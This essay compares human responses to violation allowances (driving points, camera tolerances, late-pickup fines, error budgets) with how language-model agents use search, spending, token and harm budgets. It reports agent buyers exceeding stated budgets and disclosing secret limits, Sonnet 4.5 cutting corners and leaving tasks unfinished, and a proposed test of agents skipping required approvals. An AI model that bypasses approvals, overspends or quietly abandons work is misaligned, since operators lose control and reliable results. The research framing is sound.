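Not everyone becomes careful near a limit. *Traffic offending and deterrence* used about 13 years of driver records from Victoria, Australia, and concluded that the points system appeared to work for first-time offenders but not for repeat offenders, who are most likely to be running out of points.

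In the Quebec data, drivers who had few points and were far from the limit showed no sign that the threat of losing their license restrained them. The data do not show that these drivers drove worse because they had points to spare. Showing that would require a comparison with drivers who face the same fines but have no points system.

### Speed cameras with a tolerance

A speed-camera tolerance is an allowance that never runs down. If a camera triggers only at 20 km/h or more over the limit, a driver can pass it at 15 km/h over every morning and still have the same tolerance the next day. The driver only has to be careful about the speed on each pass. A driver who knows the tolerance and cares only about the penalty should treat the speed limit plus the tolerance as the real limit.

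Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo, in *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety*, studied a two-lane rural road in Finland where the authorities lowered the speeding tolerance from 20 km/h to 4 km/h in September 2007 and told the public. Compared with a control road, the average speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2010) says this share fell by half, which implies a drop from about 24% to 12%. Speeds over a 6.5 km stretch fell slightly more, by 3.3 to 3.6 km/h, so drivers did not just brake at the camera.

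A minority of drivers had evidently been using the tolerance. About three quarters of vehicles were within the speed limit even when the cameras were set to allow up to 20 km/h above it, and cutting the tolerance by 16 km/h lowered the average speed by less than a sixth of that amount. The other drivers may not have known about the tolerance, may not have wanted to go faster, or may have regarded the posted limit as the rule whether or not it was enforced.

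The drop in average speed is also rather large to have come from speeding drivers alone. If only the 24% had slowed down, they would have had to slow by about 10 km/h each. Some drivers who were already within the limit probably slowed too, perhaps because of the publicity. Because the authorities announced the stricter threshold when they introduced it, the trial can't separate its effect from the effect of reminding drivers about the cameras.

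ETSC adds that the number of offenses processed did not increase, even though the cameras now had a lower threshold for recording an offense. Enough drivers slowed to below the new threshold to offset the change.

### Fines for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who at first didn't know how much rule-breaking their day-care center would tolerate, and then learned something about it. The ten private centers, in Haifa, Israel, closed at 4 p.m. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late. When they did, a teacher had to wait with the child.

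After four weeks of observation, six of the centers, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child picked up ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine lasted twelve weeks and then ended without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per center per week.

| Centers | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centers | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
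|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine showed parents how little they risked by being late. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as the center refusing to keep the child. An owner willing to do that would probably not bother with a 10-shekel fine, so parents could infer that nothing worse was coming. Ending the fine gave them no new reason to worry. The increase took three or four weeks to develop, which fits with parents testing the centers a little at a time.

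On this account, the parents at first didn't know how many violations would be tolerated or what would happen if they went over the limit, so they stayed well below it. The fine introduced a small charge for each violation and, as far as they could tell, removed the limit. The double pendulum agent also stayed far below its limit when it couldn't observe its allowance, and used much more of the allowance when it could.

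Another possible explanation is that parents had felt morally obliged to be punctual, out of consideration for the teacher, and stopped feeling obliged once they could pay for the extra time. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, ran an experiment to test this. They paid participants in advance for a task. Participants who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some could break the agreement for free, while others had to pay the partner either a small sum or one in proportion to the extra work.

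Average performance was the same in all three groups, but participants reacted in opposite ways. Those who cared about other people's outcomes complied less when they had to pay the partner, and selfish ones complied more. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, and so couldn't compensate the partner, the considerate participants complied more than they did without any payment. A penalty thus seems to become a price when people can see it as a fair exchange with the person they have let down. This explanation fits Haifa imperfectly because the teacher who waited received none of the money, though parents may have felt that they were compensating the center.

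Legal scholars later described the day-care situation to people in an online survey. Respondents said the fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. This is a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire, though people may not predict their own behavior well.

Late pickups fell in a French town after it began charging parents for them, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine charged families who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centers. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The 2012 estimate comes from the eleven centers with complete records, where the count for January to May fell from 271 to 157, although it rose in three of them. There was no control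 group.

The town's rules included a small violation allowance. A family's first delay of the school year was free if it lasted no more than fifteen minutes, but if the family was late again, it paid for both delays. At €3 per quarter of an hour, a second short delay would bring a bill of €6. A parent who had been late once could therefore avoid paying for that delay by not being late again, whereas an ordinary allowance doesn't reward restraint in this way. Deschamps and Pénin don't isolate the effect of this rule.

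They attribute the fall to other differences from Haifa. The town spent a year preparing the scheme with a group that included parents, and justified it by the staff's need to get home rather than by the cost. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, up to €10 per quarter of an hour. The town also warned that it might exclude families who were repeatedly late, but it didn't say after how many delays, and it had excluded no one by the time of the study. Parents knew the charge but still didn't know the worst that could happen, so if Gneezy and Rustichini are right about Haifa, this uncertainty may explain much of the fall.

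### Downtime that engineers are supposed to use

Google's error budgets are violation allowances that engineers are supposed to use. A service with a 99.9% uptime target, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes every 30 days. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) compare an error budget to a household budget, which a family may spend but not exceed.

A team gains nothing from downtime itself, but every new release may cause some. Google judges its product developers largely on how quickly they release and its reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails, so the two groups have reason to disagree about how much risk to take. They use the budget to settle this. According to USENIX (2015), product managers set an uptime target for the quarter, a monitoring system measures the actual uptime, and the difference is the remaining allowance. Developers may keep releasing as long as uptime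 is above the target.

The people involved therefore know their remaining allowance far better than Quebec's drivers do, and Google wants those with plenty left to take more risk. It aims to exceed an availability target, "but not by much", and treats the target as "both a minimum and a maximum".

Google has deliberately shut down a service because it failed too rarely. Chubby, an internal system that other Google programs use to coordinate their work, was so dependable that engineers began to build products that couldn't run without it. Google's reliability engineers therefore started to cause planned outages in quarters when Chubby had too little unplanned downtime. They wanted other teams to discover their dependence before a real failure exposed it. Unused allowance caused a problem here that it would not cause with speeding, because nobody comes to rely on a driver staying under the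 limit.

Teams that use too much of their error budget face mild and partly gradual consequences. In one policy Google Cloud describes, engineers first receive automatic alerts that the target is at risk. If they can't protect it alone, they ask the developers for help, and they block releases once the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* requires a team whose service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks to halt all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Google states that the halt is not a punishment, but developers who want to release still have a reason to avoid it.

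A well-run team should then behave much like the agent with three chances. With 40 minutes of allowed downtime left, it can release a feature that might cause a ten-minute outage. With five minutes left, it should wait or test the feature further, unless the feature is valuable enough to justify a freeze on further releases. Google's guides describe how teams are supposed to act, which is weaker evidence than records of what they did. A team might also use its spare minutes on careless releases that bring users very little.

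How the budget renews affects that temptation. A quarterly reset gives a team a reason to rush out risky releases before its unused balance expires. Under the four-week rule, the balance has no single expiry date. Each minute of downtime is returned to the budget four weeks after the outage, much as a driver's points disappear two years after the conviction. A team with no recent outages therefore keeps its full allowance while it waits for a release to be ready.

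## Telling a language-model agent what it has left

The double pendulum experiment showed that a visible balance has little effect on a simulated robot unless training ties it to reward. A language model's training data already includes many descriptions of people rationing what they have left, so adding "three left" to its prompt may change its next action without further training.

The evidence comes from agents with limited budgets of searches, money or tokens, and they may not behave the same way with a violation allowance.

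### A running count of searches

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions that take persistent web research to answer. An agent could search, which returned short descriptions of pages, or open a page and read it. Each tool had its own limit, usually 100 uses. A run ended when the agent answered or used up either limit.

An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed 100 searches but used an average of 14.24 and opened 1.36 pages. It answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly, so in most runs it failed with more than 80 searches unused. Lowering the limit to 30 barely changed the average number of searches, which fell to 13.77. Liu and colleagues observed that the agent stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

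Their remedy, Budget Tracker, leaves the model unchanged and adds text in two places. At the start, the agent reads how its limits work and what to do at each level of remaining budget. After every tool result, it reads how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain.

Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three sets of questions. The agent without the tracker stopped improving once its limit reached about 100, while the agent with the tracker kept improving as the limit grew. The paper shows those later gains only in a plot, but it gives figures for equal limits on three kinds of work. The calls in the first row of the table are searches only.

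| Task | Limit | Calls without tracker | Calls with tracker | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 10 | 7.87 | 8.48 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Customer service | 10 | 6.29 | 5.38 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service | 30 | 6.59 | 6.66 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| Customer service | 50 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Coding | 50 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
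| Coding | 70 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker raised success in every row but hardly changed the number of calls. The largest increase in calls was 8%, in web research, and the customer-service agent with a limit of 10 made 14% fewer. With a limit of 50, that agent finished with about 43 calls unused, even though the tracker showed they were available. Evidently, showing a language model its remaining budget doesn't routinely make it use the budget up.

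A tracker showing the remaining balance made the customer-service agent more responsive to the limit. When the limit rose from 10 to 50, the agent with the tracker made 27% more calls, compared with 5% more for the agent without it. In coding, the tracker's benefit at a limit of 50 probably came from timing. Both agents used about 46 calls, but the one without the tracker may often have reached the limit before finishing a solution.

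Liu and colleagues also report that the tracker cut searches by 40% at about the same accuracy, but they compared an agent that had the tracker and a limit of 10 with one that had no tracker and a limit of 100. When both had a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker searched slightly more and opened nearly twice as many pages.

### The number and the advice around it

These results don't isolate the effect of knowing the balance, because Budget Tracker's text also includes advice on how to use the budget. Liu and colleagues report that each update includes the sentence "Make the best use of the available resources." Under the opening instructions, an agent with at least 70% of its budget left should send three to five searches at once and open up to three pages. With 30% to 70% left, it should send two or three searches, and below 30% it should send one. Below 10%, it should use a tool only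 if it has to.

The instructions also require the agent to justify its choice of tools based on its remaining budget. Liu and colleagues present transcripts in which an agent with a large budget notes how much it has and searches broadly, while one with a small budget chooses its searches carefully. This could be good judgment about a scarce resource, or the agent could just be following its instructions.

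The same template would encourage violations if a prompt used it for a violation allowance. An agent with ten permitted edits to locked files would read advice to make three to five of them at once while at least seven remained. If it then made more edits than an agent without this text, the advice would be the obvious explanation. An experimenter could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of knowing the balance by comparing agents that receive only the balance, only the advice, both or neither.

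A program around the agent can also control how much of the budget is used. BATS, a larger system by the same researchers, adds a planning step and a checking step. When the agent proposes an answer, the checking step accepts it, sends the agent back for more evidence or has it try another approach, depending partly on the remaining budget. With a limit of 100 searches, BATS used 87.3 on average and reached 24.6% accuracy, almost double the basic agent's score. But its program starts new attempts as long as budget remains, even after the checking step has accepted an answer, so the high usage is largely the designers' choice. When the program stopped at the first accepted answer, accuracy was 18.7%.

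Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, object that BATS relies on the model's own ability to regulate itself. In their system, software uses the balance to decide which line of research to continue. The model gives each line i a value V_i for how close it seems to an answer, and the software picks one with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}$$

where r is the share of the budget left. Suppose two lines have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the software picks the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4, and it picks the better one 94% of the time. The formula fixes how the balance affects the search, so the result doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence about its budget.

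### Buyers with more to spend

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a negotiation experiment that is a closer parallel to a violation allowance than a limit on searches is. They told buyer agents to get the lowest possible price and to accept a deal only if it was within a stated budget, which is like telling an agent to keep violations as low as possible and never exceed ten. Money the buyer agent doesn't spend belongs to the user, whereas unused searches have little value, so an agent that runs more of them has done nothing wrong.

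Nine models bargained with one another over 50 real products, such as electronics, cars and homes. The buyer knew the retail price, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale price. For each product, the buyer received one of five budgets. For a product with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale price of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560.

Buyers with larger budgets won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9% between the highest and lowest average discounts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to buyers whose budgets were at or above the retail price, who tended to accept the first offer within budget and stop bargaining.

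Part of the gap may arise because the budget limits which prices a buyer can accept. A buyer with $850 that obeys its limit can't accept less than 15% off the retail price, while one with $1,200 can pay full price. The fairest comparison is between budgets of $1,000 and $1,200, because both buyers can afford the retail price and have the same reason to bargain below it.

Some buyers with the largest budget paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these negotiations and found that the seller had often asked about the budget early on. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions to avoid doing so unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. Knowing the budget increased spending here because the buyer disclosed it to the seller. An agent could similarly reveal its violation allowance by telling a customer how many exceptions to company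 policy it could still make.

Four of the nine models overpaid in this way: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. The five stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, never did. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may bargain better.

Buyers did not always stay within a stated budget either. The share of negotiations in which they exceeded it ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the smallest Qwen model, and was 2.73% for o3. Buyers went over budget when the limit stood in the way of a deal, and never did so with the two largest budgets.

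*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) varied a stated budget from $50 to $500 for an agent shopping for headphones and told the agent to keep the figure secret. Another model read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. When the budget rose by $100, this estimate rose by only about $21. When the agent received a description of the customer instead of a budget, the estimate followed the customer's intended spending limit almost dollar for dollar.

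The test measured what the conversation revealed, not what the agent spent, and the instruction to keep the budget secret may have hidden part of the budget's effect. Still, the budget figure alone seems to have affected how the agent shopped much less than a description of the person it was shopping for. Similarly, telling an agent "our team doesn't worry much about the approval rule" might loosen its behavior more than telling it "you have eight exceptions left".

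### Overspending by misjudgment

An agent can also use up a budget because it doesn't realize how much the task will take. Lin and colleagues tested this in BAGEN with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and warehouse management. They let each agent work without a limit and recorded what it used. They then replayed the record up to each step, told the model what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible.

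In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it. They were especially slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Knowing its remaining budget wouldn't correct an agent's underestimate of what a task needs. An agent with 40% of its budget left should stop if the task needs another 80%, but it will continue if it estimates that the task needs 20%. It will then use its whole budget, just like an agent that spends whatever it has, even though the first agent was trying to finish the task.

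The models' own forecasts were good enough to be useful. Automatically stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, but it also most often declared the task impossible in runs that would have succeeded.

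Skill at the task was only weakly related to skill at forecasting. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the amount was harder, and even after further training, the model's predicted range contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

Misjudgment of this kind could waste a violation allowance too. Suppose an agent may make three changes without approval and starts moving a database, expecting the job to take two. If it takes five, the agent will break the approval rule three times and then have to stop with the database half moved. An agent that had predicted this would have asked for approval before it began.

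Lin and colleagues also compared the warehouse forecasts with a simple projection of the average rate so far. For money, the projection was often as good as the model's forecast. Applied to violations, the same method would project nine more for an agent that committed three in the first 10 of 40 steps. Software can calculate this without relying on the agent's optimistic forecasts, but the result will be misleading if violations come in bursts.

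### Finishing early as the count runs down

Some models have reacted to a shrinking balance by stopping too soon. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and a long task can fill it. According to Anthropic's current *Context windows* documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive the window's total size at the start and an update after every tool call. An update might show 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining.

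Fortune (2025) reported that the company Cognition found Sonnet 4.5 began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it neared its limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of space, even when it had plenty.

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behavior, which some people call "context anxiety". Compaction, a common way to free up space, replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Anthropic found that this wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5. The engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one.

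Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the early finishing disappeared when the same system ran with Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model may have handled long tasks better. But according to the current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic updates. If Opus 4.5 didn't receive them during those tests, their absence could explain the change. Running Opus 4.5 with and without the updates would show whether they make the difference.

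Developers can give some newer Claude models a countdown of the tokens left for a whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls the budget a "soft hint" that the model uses to pace itself and may exceed slightly to complete an action. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may refuse the task, do a much smaller version of it or stop with a partial result. Anthropic therefore advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks normally use and to start with a budget that would cover 99% of them.

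According to the same guide, if a developer's program accidentally subtracts the same tokens twice, the countdown falls too fast and the model finishes earlier than its real budget requires. This comes close to being an experiment because only the displayed number is wrong, so that number must be what changes the model's behavior. Anthropic gives no figures for how much earlier the model finishes.

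A model has good reason to save some tokens for the end, because running out mid-sentence may lose the result of hours of work, while stopping with 5% left loses little. Sonnet 4.5's mistake was to stop much too soon. Quebec's drivers also grew more careful as they neared their limit, but a driver can slow down and still finish the trip.

### Testing the reaction to strikes and error rates

None of these experiments gave an agent an allowance of violations. Liu and colleagues limited tool calls, Zhu and colleagues limited spending in dollars, and Anthropic's countdowns are in tokens. The experiments don't show how an agent would respond to "two strikes left" or "an error rate of 5% is acceptable".

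A direct test could give an agent 40 customer records to correct, some of them locked. Each change to a locked record requires approval, which takes six extra steps. Skipping the approval counts as one violation, and the eleventh violation ends the session.

Because the agent can count its own violations, the experimenter would vary how many it has left at the start instead of hiding the number. The experimenter would tell one group of agents that an earlier agent on the same account had used one of the ten allowed violations, and tell another group that it had used eight. The limit, the task and the agent's own record would be the same in both groups. If agents with nine violations left skipped approval more often than agents with two left, the cause would be the number remaining.

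A few more conditions would show why the groups differed. Approval could be instant on some locked records, so that skipping it saved nothing. An agent that still skipped approval would be treating the allowance as a target. The experimenter could also tell half of each group to keep violations as low as possible. If the difference between the groups disappeared among agents given this instruction, the agents without it had probably taken the allowance as permission.

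A tolerated error rate needs a different test, since an agent usually decides how carefully to check its work rather than whether to make an error. An agent told that 5% of its entries may be wrong could check fewer of them, so the experimenter should count checks as well as errors. The tolerance also doesn't run out as ten strikes do, unless the agent knows how many entries it will make in total.

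The effect of stated penalties would need a separate comparison. The agent could be told that it will lose one point per violation, that the session will end after the tenth, or both. The small deduction might discourage violations, or it might suggest to the agent that they don't matter much, as the fine may have done for parents in Haifa.

### From searches to violations

A number in the prompt can change an untrained model's behavior. That should also hold for violations, since the model reads both kinds of balance in the same way. The faulty countdown shows that the model can respond even to a wrong figure. The direction of the change is much less certain.

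The modest increases in searching with Budget Tracker are a poor guide to how agents would treat a violation allowance. The questions often required more searching, and the prompt encouraged it. Developers also train language models to avoid harmful actions but have little reason to train them to avoid searches. An agent might refuse to use a violation allowance at all, or the allowance might weaken its reluctance by making the violation look authorized.

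The buyers' early settlement is more relevant. They were told to minimize the price and given a separate upper limit, which seems to have distracted them from minimizing. An agent told to keep violations low and never exceed ten could similarly treat nine as a success, though it would probably need to gain something from the violations, as the buyers gained a quick deal.

Underestimating what a task needs should carry over whenever violations are a by-product of the work, as in the database example, but it matters less when each violation is a separate shortcut that the agent can decline. Whether agents also finish early depends on what happens at the limit. An agent has a similar reason to finish while it can if the eleventh violation ends the session, but it can keep working within the rules if the eleventh only means that every further change needs approval.

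Enforcement also differs. Liu and colleagues' agents could not exceed their limit, because a program can refuse the 101st search. Many rules can't be enforced this way, because the program can't always recognize a violation before it happens. For those rules, the out-of-budget purchases are a better guide than the searches, and those purchases happened only when the limit was tight.

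## Training language models with the allowance in view

Telling a language model its remaining balance can change its behavior even without further training. Training can strengthen or remove that reaction. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven rewards for agents that could always see their balance. The budgets covered steps, tool calls and tokens, but a developer could use the same rewards for a violation allowance.

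### The same balance under different rewards

Lamb and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent carries out everyday requests by writing code that calls simulated apps, such as a music or payment service. In BabyAI, it finds its way around a grid and handles objects. Each agent learned to manage one kind of budget: steps, app calls or tokens in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI.

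The budget varied between episodes. In AppWorld, for example, the larger model's step budget was chosen at random from 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. Lamb and colleagues based these numbers on how many steps an agent used when it trained on task success alone, so the smallest was very tight and the largest covered about 90% of that agent's runs. The budgeted agent saw its total budget at the start and the remainder after every turn. Its prompt also included an instruction to stay strictly within the budget and advice on how to economize, such as putting several app calls into one step.

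Let R be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, and let C̄ be its utilization, which is above 1 when it overspends. The term **1**[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Four of the rewards are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Task alone:}\quad & R\\
\text{Success within budget:}\quad & R\cdot\mathbf{1}[\bar C\le 1]\\
\text{Fixed penalty:}\quad & R\cdot\mathbf{1}[\bar C\le 1]-\mathbf{1}[\bar C>1]\\
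\text{Charge from the first action:}\quad & R-\min\left(1,\ \bar C/2\right)
\end{aligned}$$

With a budget of 20 steps, they give these scores:

| Outcome | Task alone | Success within budget | Fixed penalty | Charge from the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 10 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Success in 20 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success in 30 steps | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Failure in 10 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
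| Failure in 30 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

Only the last reward is higher for a success in 10 steps than for a success in 20. Lamb and colleagues took the fixed penalty from the training of Kimi K3 and the early charge from the training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both large Chinese models.

In AppWorld, when the larger model's reward depended only on the task, it spent more on harder tasks but about the same amount whatever budget it read. When the reward also depended on the budget, its use of steps and tokens generally rose with the stated allowance, most clearly on hard tasks. Both versions of the model had read the same balance throughout training, so the difference came from the reward. The double pendulum agent behaved like the model with the task-only reward when it could see its balance but had no penalty for overspending.

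The task-only agent may have learned to disregard its budget during its 120 rounds of training, in which the budget never affected its reward, so this doesn't show that an untrained model would ignore its budget.

### Whether the extra spending was worth it

Agents that spent more also completed more tasks, which suggests that they used at least some of the larger allowance well. Some of the change was in how many app calls they made per step. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained on three of the budget-dependent rewards made about 1.9 calls per step, and with a budget of 32 they made 1.5 to 1.6. The task-only agent made about one call per step at every budget. Combining calls saves steps, but the agent then acts without seeing the result of each call. A larger budget lets it check results as it goes, which could be sensible caution or just a less efficient habit.

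Comparing generous budgets would help to tell these apart. If success stops rising at 25 steps but the agent still uses more steps with a stated budget of 36 than with one of 29, the extra steps don't help it succeed. Lamb and colleagues plot success and steps used but don't make this comparison. In one of their examples, a BabyAI agent with seven turns wrote, "This should take 5 turns maximum, well within my 7 turn budget." It finished in four, although using all seven would have earned the same reward.

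Agents made many more app calls on harder tasks, but the number changed little with the stated allowance. This may be because an agent can merge two steps into one but can't merge two app calls. If a task needs 12 calls, a budget of 30 gives the agent little reason to make more. Violations could also depend mostly on the task, or they could vary with the allowance. If an agent has to enter a restricted folder to finish its work, the allowance may make little difference. An agent that can skip an approval to save time has more room to adjust its behavior to the allowance.

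### Charging from the first action

The agent attempts the same task eight times with the same budget. The training method then reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average and discourages those below it. Suppose the budget is 20 steps and all eight attempts succeed, four in 8 steps and four in 16. If the reward is for success within budget, every attempt scores 1, so the agent learns nothing from the group. If every step lowers the reward, starting with the first, the short attempts score 0.8 and the long ones 0.6, and training favors the short ones.

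A reward for success within budget can still shorten an agent's work indirectly. An agent that usually needs 18 of its 20 steps will sometimes need 22 and lose the reward, so training favors finishing with steps to spare. This pressure disappears once the budget is large enough that overruns are rare.

The early penalty depends on the share of the budget used, so each step lowers the reward by 0.05 when the budget is 10 but by only about 0.017 when it is 29. An extra step is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points with the small budget, but by only about 1.7 points with the large one. If a developer used the same formula for violations, a larger allowance would reduce the penalty for each violation. A fixed penalty per violation would avoid this.

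In theory, then, the early charge should lower spending within the budget. Lamb and colleagues don't show by how much, because they give average spending only in plots and don't compare it between rewards with and without an early charge. For each reward, they also calculated how far the agent's rate of success within budget fell short of the best reward's, averaged over all budgets and settings. The shortfall was 3.75 percentage points for the reward with the early charge and 3.33 for the reward for success within budget. They conclude that early pressure to finish doesn't necessarily help.

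A difference of 0.42 points is too small to mean much. Most comparisons rest on a single training run, and when Lamb and colleagues repeated the training for one reward, the results differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. Their two main measures are success within budget and the share of runs that stay within budget, and neither improves when an agent already within budget uses less. With a violation allowance, using less would be the main benefit. If an early charge halved violations and lowered success by half a point, many operators would choose it.

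The fixed penalty generally produced the best compliance, but its success rate fell 6 points short. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made agents hesitate near the limit. Cutting off each training run at the budget led to a larger shortfall of 7.56 points. An agent trained this way never exceeds its budget during training, but it also never experiences the consequences of overspending, so its record of compliance doesn't show that it has learned to stop by itself.

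Two other rewards count overspending as a violation and allow it in 5% of episodes at each budget. This 5% is a violation allowance in the strict sense, but the prompt omits it and requires the agent to stay within budget every time. The penalty adjusts like the courier's Lagrange multiplier, so it falls for an agent that overspends in only 2% of episodes. Because the penalty is capped, the agent may also settle at a rate above 5%.

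What the agents learned carried over to budgets they hadn't trained on and, for step budgets, to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. All this evidence comes from two sizes of one model family in simulated environments. Lamb and colleagues didn't test the balance separately from the advice in the prompt, so the results show only their combined effect.

### Exact lengths and maximum lengths

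Training can also turn a limit into a target, and researchers have sometimes done this on purpose. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to control how long it reasons about a mathematics problem. Each prompt ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The first reward was

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,\lvert n_{\text{target}}-n_{\text{used}}\rvert,\qquad \alpha=0.0003$$

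Under this formula, unused tokens lower the reward as much as excess ones. If the target is 3,600 tokens, a model that stops at 1,600 with the right answer scores 0.4, but it scores 1 if it keeps going until 3,600.

They then trained the same model further with a reward for staying under a maximum:

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\operatorname{clip}\left(\alpha\,(n_{\text{max}}-n_{\text{used}})+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

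The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer that uses all 3,600 tokens scores 0.5, and one that uses 2,600 scores 0.8. The score reaches 1 at about 1,930 tokens, and shortening the answer further doesn't raise it.

In mathematics, the model given an exact target came within about 3% of the requested length on average, although individual answers typically missed by about 18%. The error was much larger on other subjects, especially when the target was long and the questions needed little reasoning. The model given a maximum was slightly more accurate, sometimes with about half as many tokens, because it could stop early on easy problems.

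Some of the extra tokens were more than padding. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in answers of around 4,000 tokens as in answers of around 500. An agent that aims at a limit may therefore put the surplus to use, so looking for pointless actions wouldn't be enough to identify the habit. The habit also seems easy to change. Aggarwal and Welleck used 700 rounds of training to teach the exact target and only 120 more to teach the maximum.

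*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two stages in a much larger project. The developers added the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" to each prompt and trained for about 300 rounds with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the maximum-length reward. They apparently used this wording in both stages. If so, the model lost reward in the first stage for using fewer tokens than the stated maximum. Such a reward can teach a model to treat a maximum as a target.

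In *BudgetThinker* (2025), the model receives signals about its remaining budget as it writes, and its length reward depends on how far the answer's length is from the budget, whether over or under. An agent trained this way would probably use nearly all of its budget whenever it could, but at least part of the cause would be the reward rather than the visible balance.

*LACONIC* (2026) limits answer length by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. The average length quickly fell below the limit, which ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and then stayed near it. Unlike the exact-length reward, this method doesn't penalize short answers. Longer answers were still useful, so the model ended near its limit, just as the courier robot did.

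Even when a model isn't penalized for using tokens within a budget, it can learn to use fewer if several tasks share that budget. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model several problems at once and one token budget for all of them. A long answer to the first problem may leave too few tokens for the last, so the model has a reason to save tokens that it wouldn't have if the budget were ample for a single problem. The model learned to write less on easy problems, and it continued to do so when it later received one problem at a time. A violation allowance that covers many tasks could discourage trivial violations in the same way.

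### Limits on harmful answers

The limits discussed so far apply to resources, but developers have also trained language models under limits on harm. In the best-known method, the model doesn't see how much of its allowance remains. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. The method uses separate judgments of helpfulness and harm to train a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

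The researchers first wrote the constraint to require a cost of zero or less for every answer. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −4 and one at +6 average exactly −3, the stricter limit. That limit leaves less room for harmful answers, but it isn't an allowance for a set number of them. Utilization also has no clear meaning when the limit is zero or negative.

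When the average cost is below the limit, training lowers the weight on harm. Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage because it avoids "over-optimization", and report that the third round mostly maintained the harmlessness already reached. Even so, the share of answers to the test questions that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% after three rounds. Some of the remaining harm may be due to the falling weight, but some probably comes from questions unlike those in training.

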